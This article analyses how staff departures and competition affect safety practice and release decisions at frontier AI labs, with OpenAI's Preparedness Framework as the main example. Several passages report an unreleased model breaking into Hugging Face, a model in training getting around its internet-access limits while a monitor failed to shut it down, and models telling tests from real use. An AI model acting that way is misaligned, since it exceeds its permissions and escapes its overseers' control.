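# Staff departures and competitive pressure at AI labs: effects on safety practice and release decisions

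## How AI labs decide on releases, and who has left them

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta are the best known, and China has several more. Since 2020 these companies have lost many founders and senior researchers. Some joined rivals or started their own companies, some gave no reason, and some said as they left that competition with other labs was taking priority over safety work. People inside and outside the industry disagree about how the departures and competition have affected the care labs take in testing their models and deciding whether to release them.

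AI labs write most of the rules they follow when deciding whether to release a model. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, and most risk management in the field is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework, though nobody yet knows what would legally count as a breach, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

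### From trained model to launch

A release decision is a lab's choice to ship a model, delay it, restrict access to it or cancel it. OpenAI is a useful example because it has a written policy on who decides what. The second version of that policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was published in April 2025. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026, saying the policy no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI continued to rate models against the framework's thresholds that autumn, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched on 17 November.

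Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. OpenAI's staff may then use it for a while before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage with its own testing and monitoring.

OpenAI first decides whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some agents that only its staff will use, and updates with an unexpectedly large jump in ability. A launch is exempt if it has no plausible chance of reaching a danger level that existing safeguards don't already address. In doubtful cases, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides.

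The next step is internal evaluation. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and a lab may run one before or after release. OpenAI runs a set of automated evaluations on each covered model, each with a preset score that signals possible danger. The testers use the model's highest settings and a variant that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools may later draw more out of the same model. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before launch. The staff who compile the results into a Capabilities Report have no power to hold the launch, but their findings may persuade someone with that power.

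Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the lab that test its models or review its safety claims. One of them, SecureBio, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and handed in its final report on the 13th, four days before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the separate biological filters around it switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every one. (The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

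So an organisation with no say over the launch date got the model changed within three weeks. It could do this because OpenAI offered it the chance. The framework commits OpenAI to outside testing only if the company judges that a launch warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy for Californian and European law, OpenAI "may" seek outside input. Access has widened recently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the day before the GPT-6.2 launch, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on site as assessors in a secure environment.

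Labs then compare the findings with their capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their frameworks require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. For instance, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give.

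OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it announced the update after concluding that its Astra model might already be at Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating two weeks later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also at Critical for cybersecurity, and at High in the other two fields.

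OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, uses "holistic judgment" as well as test scores to determine the level. It reads the Capabilities Report and, for a model past a threshold, a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework has a competitor clause, which lets a lab change its safeguards because of what rivals do.

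All of this is advice to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. It can also make decisions without the group's participation; OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership accepts or rejects the remaining risk, decides whether to go ahead, and allots the resources for the safety work that the reports depend on. It can use this authority to stop a launch or to push one through. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

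OpenAI's chief executive answers to the board of directors, whose Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The framework of two months later has softer wording. It gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and call for reports, while the full board may reverse a decision. That procedure doesn't require the committee's approval before launch, so directors have to step in on their own initiative. They have a legal reason to do so, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure, obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But a board's power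 to overrule a chief executive may be limited in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

The system card, which some labs call a "model card", comes last. It is the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day. It covers training, internal use, each of the three risk areas and the safeguards. OpenAI promises to include its reasoning for the launch, but may redact or summarise it. Because the card comes out with the model, outsiders can use it to criticise a release but not to delay it.

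Most other labs are vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. The researchers could not tell from most of the frameworks who made the final decision or held a veto, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. They graded written commitments, which a lab may exceed or ignore in practice, and nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry. Still, a lab that adopted all the best practices already in its peers' frameworks would have scored 54%.

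### Who has left

Everyone at OpenAI below the chief executive has to work by persuasion, so it matters a good deal who those people are and where in the company they work. A standalone safety team has its own head, has safety as its main job, and is separate from the groups that build products. Embedded safety staff work inside research or product groups. OpenAI has closed several standalone teams. Carrier Management (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI to its intended objectives, in the same month that both the team's leaders left. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that OpenAI closed its Preparedness team in August 2026.

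The table below lists the best-known departures up to June 2026. Several come from Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, which covers a week of high-profile moves that month. Where a row names no outlet, the person or the lab gave the reason publicly.

| Date | Person | Role | Lab left | Next employer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 | Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | OpenAI | Anthropic (co-founder) | A different vision of how to build AI safely |
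| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Vice president and engineering fellow | Google | None | To speak freely about AI's dangers; said Google had acted responsibly |
| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | OpenAI | AI Futures Project (founder) | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
| Apr 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | OpenAI | Own investment firm | Dismissed over an alleged leak, which Aschenbrenner disputed |
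| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence (co-founder) | A personally meaningful project |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Safety had come second to products |
| Aug 2024 | John Schulman | Co-founder | OpenAI | Anthropic | To focus on alignment and technical work; denied that OpenAI had withheld support |
| Sept 2024 | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | Thinking Machines (co-founder) | Time for own exploration |
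| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser, AGI readiness | OpenAI | Own non-profit | To work and publish more independently |
| Nov 2024 | Lilian Weng | Vice president, research and safety | OpenAI | Thinking Machines (co-founder) | Something new after seven years |
| June 2025 | Shengjia Zhao | Researcher, ChatGPT co-creator | OpenAI | Meta | None |
| Aug 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Co-founder | xAI | Own investment firm | To back AI safety research and start-ups |
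| Oct 2025 | Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | Thinking Machines | Meta | Personal reasons, in the company's account |
| Nov 2025 | Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist | Meta | Own start-up | To build AI that models the physical world |
| Jan 2026 | Barret Zoph | Co-founder | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | "Alleged misconduct", in Axios' report |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research | Anthropic | None announced | Difficulty of letting values govern actions |
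| Feb 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | Researcher | OpenAI | None announced | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer | Researcher, Transformer co-author | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | None in Axios' report |
| June 2026 | John Jumper | Researcher, Nobel laureate for AlphaFold | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | None in Axios' report |
| June 2026 | Barret Zoph | Returning researcher | OpenAI | None announced | Unexplained, according to Axios |

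Leike and Kokotajlo most clearly resigned over safety, since each said that the lab was failing at it. Amodei's case is similar. Hinton's is different, because Hinton left to talk about danger but had no complaint against Google. Hitzig and Sharma resigned within a few days of each other in February 2026. Hitzig objected to a business model, and Sharma's letter ranged well beyond Anthropic, though *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presented that week's resignations as a warning from safety researchers.

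Money or computing power may explain why Zhao, Shazeer and Jumper moved from one lab to a direct rival. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of Shazeer's start-up team, and Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic could both offer shares ahead of a stock market listing. It also reports that top researchers consider whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly, so a move to a rival can be partly a judgement about safety. Aschenbrenner was dismissed, and given the charge against Zoph at Thinking Machines, Zoph's departure was closer to a dismissal than to a protest. Sutskever and Murati gave reasons too general to rule out any motive.

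The reasons people give for leaving are weak evidence, because they may want to flatter a new employer or, if they still hold shares in the old one, stay polite about it. Until May 2024 OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised not to criticise the company. A list of departures also leaves out people who change jobs within a company. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as OpenAI's head of preparedness to become an intern on a healthcare team there, as *Obsolete* reported in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. His move may have been as large a loss to the preparedness work as a resignation.

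### Cause and coincidence

If a lab tests its models less thoroughly in the year after its head of safety resigns, the resignation may have caused the decline by removing the person who argued for more testing. The decline may also have started earlier and driven that person out, or commercial pressure may have caused both. The first two seem to have happened together at OpenAI in May 2024. Leike complained of a decline that was already under way, which makes his departure an effect of it. OpenAI then disbanded the team that he and Sutskever had led. That looks like a consequence of the departure, though a company that had already lost interest in the team might have closed it anyway.

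A cause is harder to isolate in August 2026. Around the time OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, losing other leaders, rewriting its framework, and dealing with an unreleased model that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Any of these could explain a change in how the company oversees risk.

Growth makes departure counts harder to interpret, too. A lab that loses a tenth of its staff each year loses 50 people when it employs 500 and 500 when it employs 5,000, even if people feel the same about working there. Growth also brings more product launches, and so more occasions for disputes about safety.

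Some changes that look like haste also have a technical explanation. OpenAI justified its reliance on automated evaluations in 2025 by saying that advances in reasoning let it produce better models more often, with less training than before. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but it isn't obviously false, since even a lab with no rivals could have had more models to test. It doesn't explain why OpenAI would release models as fast as it can make them, and competition is a plausible reason for that.

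The order of events helps a little in separating the effects of departures from those of competition, since a resignation can't have caused a policy change that came before it. It would help more to compare labs that faced the same rivals but kept their senior staff, or lost them under less pressure, if such labs exist. The best evidence would be internal records from the time of a particular launch, showing who asked for a delay, why, and who overruled them. Outsiders rarely see such records, and much of what they know about these disputes comes from people who were overruled and later left.

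## Do departures weaken a lab's safety work? The opposing views

Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage and David Robinson all worked on safety or policy at OpenAI, left between April 2024 and the autumn of 2026, and publicly explained why. Their accounts provide most of the case that a lab's safety work suffers when people like them leave. Skeptics can accept that the four were good at their jobs and still doubt that a company with thousands of employees and a written safety policy depends on a few particular people.

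### Four accounts from OpenAI

Leike's complaint was largely about resources. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team, which he led with Ilya Sutskever. Leike wrote in a thread when he left in May 2024 that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, as CNN (2024) reported. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the team's closure as a sign that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That may be right, but a company could also take the risk seriously and still think that research on AI far beyond anything then in existence should get lower priority for scarce chips.

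*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that about 16 of them were left by August 2024. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than an organised protest. He had left OpenAI four months earlier, and his estimate doesn't count new hires. It is therefore a better measure of lost experience than of how many people at OpenAI were working on AGI safety.

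Brundage was the mildest of the four. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI and was advising its executives and board on how ready they were for AGI when he left in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. He treated whether they were on course to be ready in time as a separate question. He still recommended the company as a place to work, especially on safety. His reason, which bears directly on whether departures matter, was that the law settles so little about frontier AI that people inside the companies make many of the decisions, and each of them helps to form the culture.

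Robinson's account, published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, is the most recent and probably the best informed about releases. He led transparency work on the safety team, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. As Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his essay, OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson thinks this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

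He had recent examples, including an unreleased OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face that summer without anyone at OpenAI knowing. OpenAI then tightened its controls, but a model in training still got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down but only alerted staff, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

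Robinson wants labs to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague who had worked in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and that it is tightening security and working more with outside testers.

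Robinson describes OpenAI as taking too little care while he worked there, and he calls his colleagues smart and hard-working. Leike describes a shortage that began before he resigned. Both accounts support the claim that something was wrong with OpenAI's safety work, but neither shows that departures made it worse. Showing that would require an explanation of how departures weaken safety work.

### How a departure could do damage

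The most obvious loss is know-how. Much of what a safety team learns never gets into a policy: which test gave a misleading result last time, how long a proper investigation takes, what nearly went wrong in an earlier launch. Robinson left with his knowledge of 12 launches. Brundage's teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, and had led the work on the company's first several system cards. The loss affects current models as well as speculative future ones. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the most effective ways of controlling the language models already on sale, for instance to stop them writing malware.

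Still, departures can only remove knowledge that a lab once had. Robinson says he knew of nobody at OpenAI with a background in nuclear or aviation safety. If the company employed no such person, keeping all of its safety staff would not have closed the gap that worries him most.

A departing employee's standing is harder to replace than their knowledge. At OpenAI, people below the chief executive can only advise on a launch, so their influence depends on whether the chief executive feels obliged to listen. An adviser may have earned that standing by co-founding the company or being right in an earlier argument, and a successor doesn't inherit it with the job. Kokotajlo thought the decisive loss of this kind came before any of the 2024 resignations, when Sam Altman returned after his dismissal in November 2023 and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo told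 Goldman that this "sort of sealed the deal", though Kokotajlo had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

Leike's experience counts against this argument. He had a senior title, a company co-founder working with him and a public promise of computing power, yet he still couldn't get enough of it. If his standing had so little effect at OpenAI by the spring of 2024, losing it when he resigned can't have made much difference. The argument is probably stronger for labs where senior safety staff still win some disputes.

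A lab's outlook can also change without anyone changing their mind, if the most worried people leave first. Suppose 30 of a lab's 300 research staff would push for delay when a test result looks bad. If 14 of those 30 leave and everyone else stays, their share falls from 10% to under 6%, and a worried newcomer finds fewer allies. (The 30 and the 14 are Kokotajlo's figures; the 300 is only for illustration.) Kokotajlo gave a similar warning. He said people at a lab judge what is reasonable by the majority view and their own incentives, so it is unsurprising that labs conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race.

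This selection happens only if the people who leave are more cautious than those who stay. That was true of Leike and Kokotajlo. It is much less clear for researchers who move to a rival for more computing power or equity, and they account for a large part of the movement between labs. Kokotajlo also had friends who were still working on AGI safety at OpenAI.

Departures may also make the remaining staff less willing to speak up. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage, who had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules, thought some limits were reasonable but that they had become too much for him. Neither man says that earlier departures caused this. Departures could contribute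 if people who see a critic leave, and see nothing change, decide that objecting is pointless or would put their careers at risk.

Dismissals could have that effect more strongly than resignations. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three safety and alignment researchers. A spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. According to 爱范儿, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, responded that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved was crucial. That distinction matters because a colleague with a worry about a launch has little to fear if the three passed on commercial secrets, but good reason to keep quiet if they took a safety concern outside the approved channels.

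Leike and Brundage both tried to keep their departures from weakening safety work at OpenAI. Leike ended his thread by telling employees that they could "ship" the necessary change in culture and that he was counting on them, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024). Brundage urged colleagues to speak their minds and raise concerns inside the company, as Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reported. They would have had little reason to say these things if they believed that their exits had left no one there with influence.

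The last way departures can weaken safety is by creating competitors. Some people who leave start new companies, and each one that trains frontier models is another rival that might release first. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's closest competitors, and later Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which has since lost some of its own founders. On this view, a resignation over safety can make the problem worse in two ways, because the old lab loses a cautious voice and the field gains a competitor.

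The argument fits Anthropic best of the three companies. Anthropic sells models to the same customers as OpenAI and launches them at a similar pace, so it adds pressure whatever its founders intended. Safe Superintelligence started with a plan to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, partly to stay out of the race to ship products. It competes for researchers and chips, but it has no product launches for rivals to try to beat. Thinking Machines initially promoted openness and customisable AI and made no special claim to caution, so a disagreement over safety doesn't explain why it was founded.

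The new companies have had similar losses, even though their founders were concerned about safety. Memorandum, a newsletter, described the resignations of February 2026 as unusual because Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI safety researchers, was now losing senior safety staff too. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that September with a warning about human extinction. These departures could mean that the strain comes from the industry rather than from one badly run firm. They could equally mean that people who care enough about safety to join Anthropic are also more willing than most to resign over it.

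### Why a lab might manage without them

The best reply to these arguments is that some safety practices survived the departures. Brundage left in October 2024, and two years later OpenAI was still publishing system cards and giving outsiders early access to its models. It did both for the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, about six weeks after Robinson's essay. A policy that sets out the tests, the reports and who must read them is supposed to make practices last in this way, by turning the habits of a few early enthusiasts into other people's duties.

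Robinson's objection deserves some weight because he helped write the policy. He thinks the problem is cultural and that new rules and laws won't be enough to fix it, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Preparedness Framework leaves a lot to people's judgment, so the procedure can stay in place after the people who wrote it leave and still produce worse decisions, if those who now exercise that judgment are less experienced or less willing to give bad news. A system card that arrives on time is good evidence that the procedure exists, but weaker evidence about the quality of the argument that preceded it.

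A second reply is that a standalone safety team is often the wrong place for the work. Such a team tends to receive a model when it is nearly finished and close to launch, and can then do little except ask for filters or a delay. Someone inside the group that trains the model can object to the training data months earlier, when it is easier to change. On this argument, closing a team may bring its members closer to the decisions. Kokotajlo acknowledged that after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, some of its staff moved to teams where they could do similar work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, when OpenAI split up its Preparedness team in 2026, it gave biological risk and cyber risk to separate senior owners inside existing teams and apparently cut no jobs. One drawback, according to the same article, is that no single team now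 has a full view of the risks. An embedded researcher also answers to a manager whose main task is to release the model.

Companies also replace the people who leave. John Schulman took over Leike's responsibilities in May 2024. Brundage arranged for Achiam's new team to take some of his projects, and OpenAI's new chief economist took over the economic research group. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined in the autumn of 2026. Christiano has written that rapidly accelerating AI poses a real near-term risk of an irreversible loss of control.

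Those successors have a mixed record, though. Schulman left for Anthropic after about three months, and Achiam stayed another 21 months before leaving too. Work that changes hands twice in two years may continue officially but lose most of the people who understood why it was started. On the other hand, 21 months isn't a short stay in this industry. Brundage called his own six years "pretty long by OpenAI standards", which supports the view that much of this is ordinary turnover in a market where every rival is hiring and skilled people can set their own pay.

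Perhaps the strongest part of the case is where departing staff go. Leike and Schulman continued their alignment research at Anthropic, so the field kept their skills although OpenAI lost them. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation project became METR, which now tests models for several labs and has assessors on site at OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, also came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Outside evaluators need people who know how a lab works from the inside, and former lab employees are almost the only source of them, so without some departures very few competent people could check the labs' claims.

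This benefit comes slowly and in a different place from the loss. Christiano's departure took about five years to lead to METR assessors working inside OpenAI, and OpenAI decides how much they see. That is too slow to help a lab that loses its head of testing in March and has a launch in June.

Some critics also doubt the leavers' motives. Readers who responded to Robinson's essay online complained of a tired genre in which somebody resigns from an AI company every two weeks, praises their colleagues and mentions a crisis of conscience once their shares have vested. One proposed that every such letter state how much stock the writer held and had sold. Others suspected a stunt to make OpenAI's technology look powerful before the company sold shares to the public. A defender answered that in America people without money can't afford to be candid, and that having money doesn't make a person's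 claims false.

Departing staff may also criticize a lab publicly to help their careers. Leike joined Anthropic, a lab with a reputation for caution, in the same month he resigned, and Brundage's post invited people to advise him or join his next project. But Brundage's account was also the gentlest of the four, which suggests that career interests can discourage criticism too, since someone who needs access to the labs or wants to work at one has a reason to be polite. Personal gain is an especially poor explanation for Kokotajlo's criticism, because he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he believed that refusing would cost him his shares.

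In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall asked how far to trust Robinson, who isn't a programmer and whose job was to explain the builders' work to outsiders. Robinson says he arrived in 2023 sceptical of both the industry's boasts and predictions of catastrophe, and that three years inside persuaded him he couldn't rule catastrophe out. Marshall found this more persuasive than the same view from someone who had always held it, but noted that anyone who spends three years at a company absorbs some of its assumptions. Robinson's judgment that the company's culture is broken depends to some extent on his character, but his point about the alarm that sounded without shutting the model down doesn't, because OpenAI itself reported it.

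Another objection is that the people who left were working on a problem that didn't yet exist. In 2024 Goldman cited Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun as prominent researchers who thought the fear of AI as a threat to humanity was overblown and AGI was decades away. Someone who holds that view can accept all of Kokotajlo's numbers and still see no harm in the departures. The view became harder to maintain after a summer in which an unreleased model broke into another company.

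### Turnover in other industries

Researchers have studied staff turnover for decades, in shops, factories, hospitals and elsewhere. Park and Shaw (2013), in *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance*, pooled 110 independent correlations between turnover and organisational performance. The average correlation was −0.15, so organisations with more turnover did somewhat worse, but turnover accounted for only about 2% of the variation in performance between them. The correlation was also −0.15 for people who chose to leave, and −0.17 for layoffs. It was almost zero (−0.01) for dismissals, presumably because companies mostly dismiss people who weren't doing well.

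An effect that small favours those who think labs can absorb their losses, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. This literature measures outcomes such as productivity, sales and profit, and a lab could do well on all of those while its safety work deteriorated. The average also weights every leaver equally, whereas the argument about AI labs concerns a few people in unusual positions. And a correlation can't separate harm caused by turnover from people's tendency to leave places that are already in trouble, which is also the difficulty with Leike's case.

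Antwi and Bowblis (2018) addressed that last problem in *The Impact of Nurse Turnover on Quality of Care and Mortality in Nursing Homes*. Nursing homes are a useful comparison because mistakes there can kill and state inspectors regularly count violations. A bad home may drive its nurses away, so the two economists used local unemployment to isolate changes in turnover that were unrelated to a home's quality. Fewer nurses leave when jobs are scarce, whether their home is good or bad. The economists estimated from California data that a rise of ten percentage points in nurse turnover led to 2.2 more violations per yearly inspection, an increase of about 19%. A simple comparison that ignored the problem gave an increase of only about 1%. They also found weaker evidence that turnover increased deaths.

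The gap between 1% and 19% shows that a plain correlation can badly understate the harm, so Park and Shaw's small average is less reassuring about AI labs than it looks. The 19% estimate is sound only if unemployment affects the quality of a home solely through its staff, and a recession might also change a home's funding or its mix of residents.

The size of the effect surely doesn't carry over to AI labs. Nurses give care by hand on every shift, so a home that is short of them does worse the same day. A lab's safety researchers number in the dozens or hundreds, and their absence might not show until a model does something new. The simplest mechanism does carry over, which is that newcomers who don't know the place make more mistakes. The study provides no evidence on whether a lab listens to its remaining critics, or on whether people who leave start rivals, which nurses rarely do. Its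 outcome measure also came from inspectors who applied the same rules to every home. No one inspects AI labs in that way, which is one reason the argument about them relies so much on testimony.

### What would tell the two views apart

Some commonly cited facts fit either view. For example, both sides would expect a lab to keep publishing system cards after its safety staff leave, because companies are least likely to abandon published policies openly. The difference should appear in voluntary work. If departures matter, a lab that has lost its senior safety people should run fewer tests beyond those its framework lists, spend less time investigating unexpected results, and publish less about risks that embarrass it. If procedures and successors are enough, this work should continue at about the same level.

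If departures cause the decline in a lab's safety work, computing power and staff for safety research should hold steady until someone important leaves and drop afterwards. Leike's testimony doesn't fit that pattern, and Kokotajlo dated his concern to before November 2023. For 2024, the evidence therefore better supports the view that neglect of safety work drove people out. It is still unclear whether their departures made the neglect worse.

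One could also compare who left. If know-how matters most, losing ten experienced testers should hurt more than losing one famous co-founder who no longer ran tests. If standing matters most, the co-founder's departure should hurt more, and the damage should appear in disputes over launches and hardly at all in the quality of the test reports. Those who trust procedures would expect either loss to make little difference.

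Decisions to hold a model back are harder for the pessimists to explain. By September 2026 OpenAI had lost Leike, Brundage, Achiam and many of the people on Kokotajlo's list, and had broken up its Preparedness team, yet that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence against the view that the departures left the company unable to refuse a launch. One possible explanation is that the dangers had become so much more obvious that even a weakened organisation could see them. In that case, the departures would matter most in doubtful cases, where a weaker team might allow a launch that a stronger one would have opposed.

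The evidence so far is against the claim that departures silence the remaining staff. If each departure taught them to keep quiet, public warnings from inside the labs should have become rarer, but Constantin reported in October 2026 that employees at several leading labs had spoken out about catastrophic risk within a few weeks. That doesn't settle what happens in internal meetings, where an objection to a particular launch might do more good than a public letter about the future of humanity.

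Testing the optimists' claim that departures spread skills requires comparing organisations. If leavers take good practice with them, the labs and evaluators they join should improve by more than the lab they left declines. Anthropic's safety framework got the highest score in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, which is consistent with this claim, although a written policy may not reflect practice. Both sides could well be partly right, with OpenAI worse off for having lost these people and the field as a whole better off for having them elsewhere. Whether the net effect on safety is good would then depend on which lab builds the most dangerous model first.

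## Do faster rivals make labs less careful? The opposing views

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier lab to put too little into safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes a careful lab does more good at the front of the race than behind it. Both could be right, since pressure might make a lab less careful than it would like to be but still leave it more careful than whichever company would take its place.

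### A race on paper

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the worry about competition. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

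A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two labs know each other's capability, that enmity is 1, and that one lab leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety of 0.5, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. It has reason to do so, because winning gives it almost a 30% chance of success and losing gives it nothing it values. The leader then has to cut its precautions too. This stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.2, because even a follower with no precautions can then only draw level. The chance of disaster is then 80%. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

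In general, if the leader's safety is s, its lead is Δ and the enmity is e, the follower gets s(1 − e) by letting the leader win and at most s − Δ by undercutting it. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity to 0.5 would raise the safety of the lab with the 0.2 lead from 0.2 to 0.4, and would let the lab with the 0.6 lead take every precaution.

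This limit comes from the follower's incentives, so a leader that cares about safety for its own sake is not much better placed than one that doesn't. If the leader takes more precautions than Δ/e, a less careful rival overtakes it and builds the AI instead.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the risk with any number of teams, depending on how much the teams know about each other. The table applies their formulas to teams with enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

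| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

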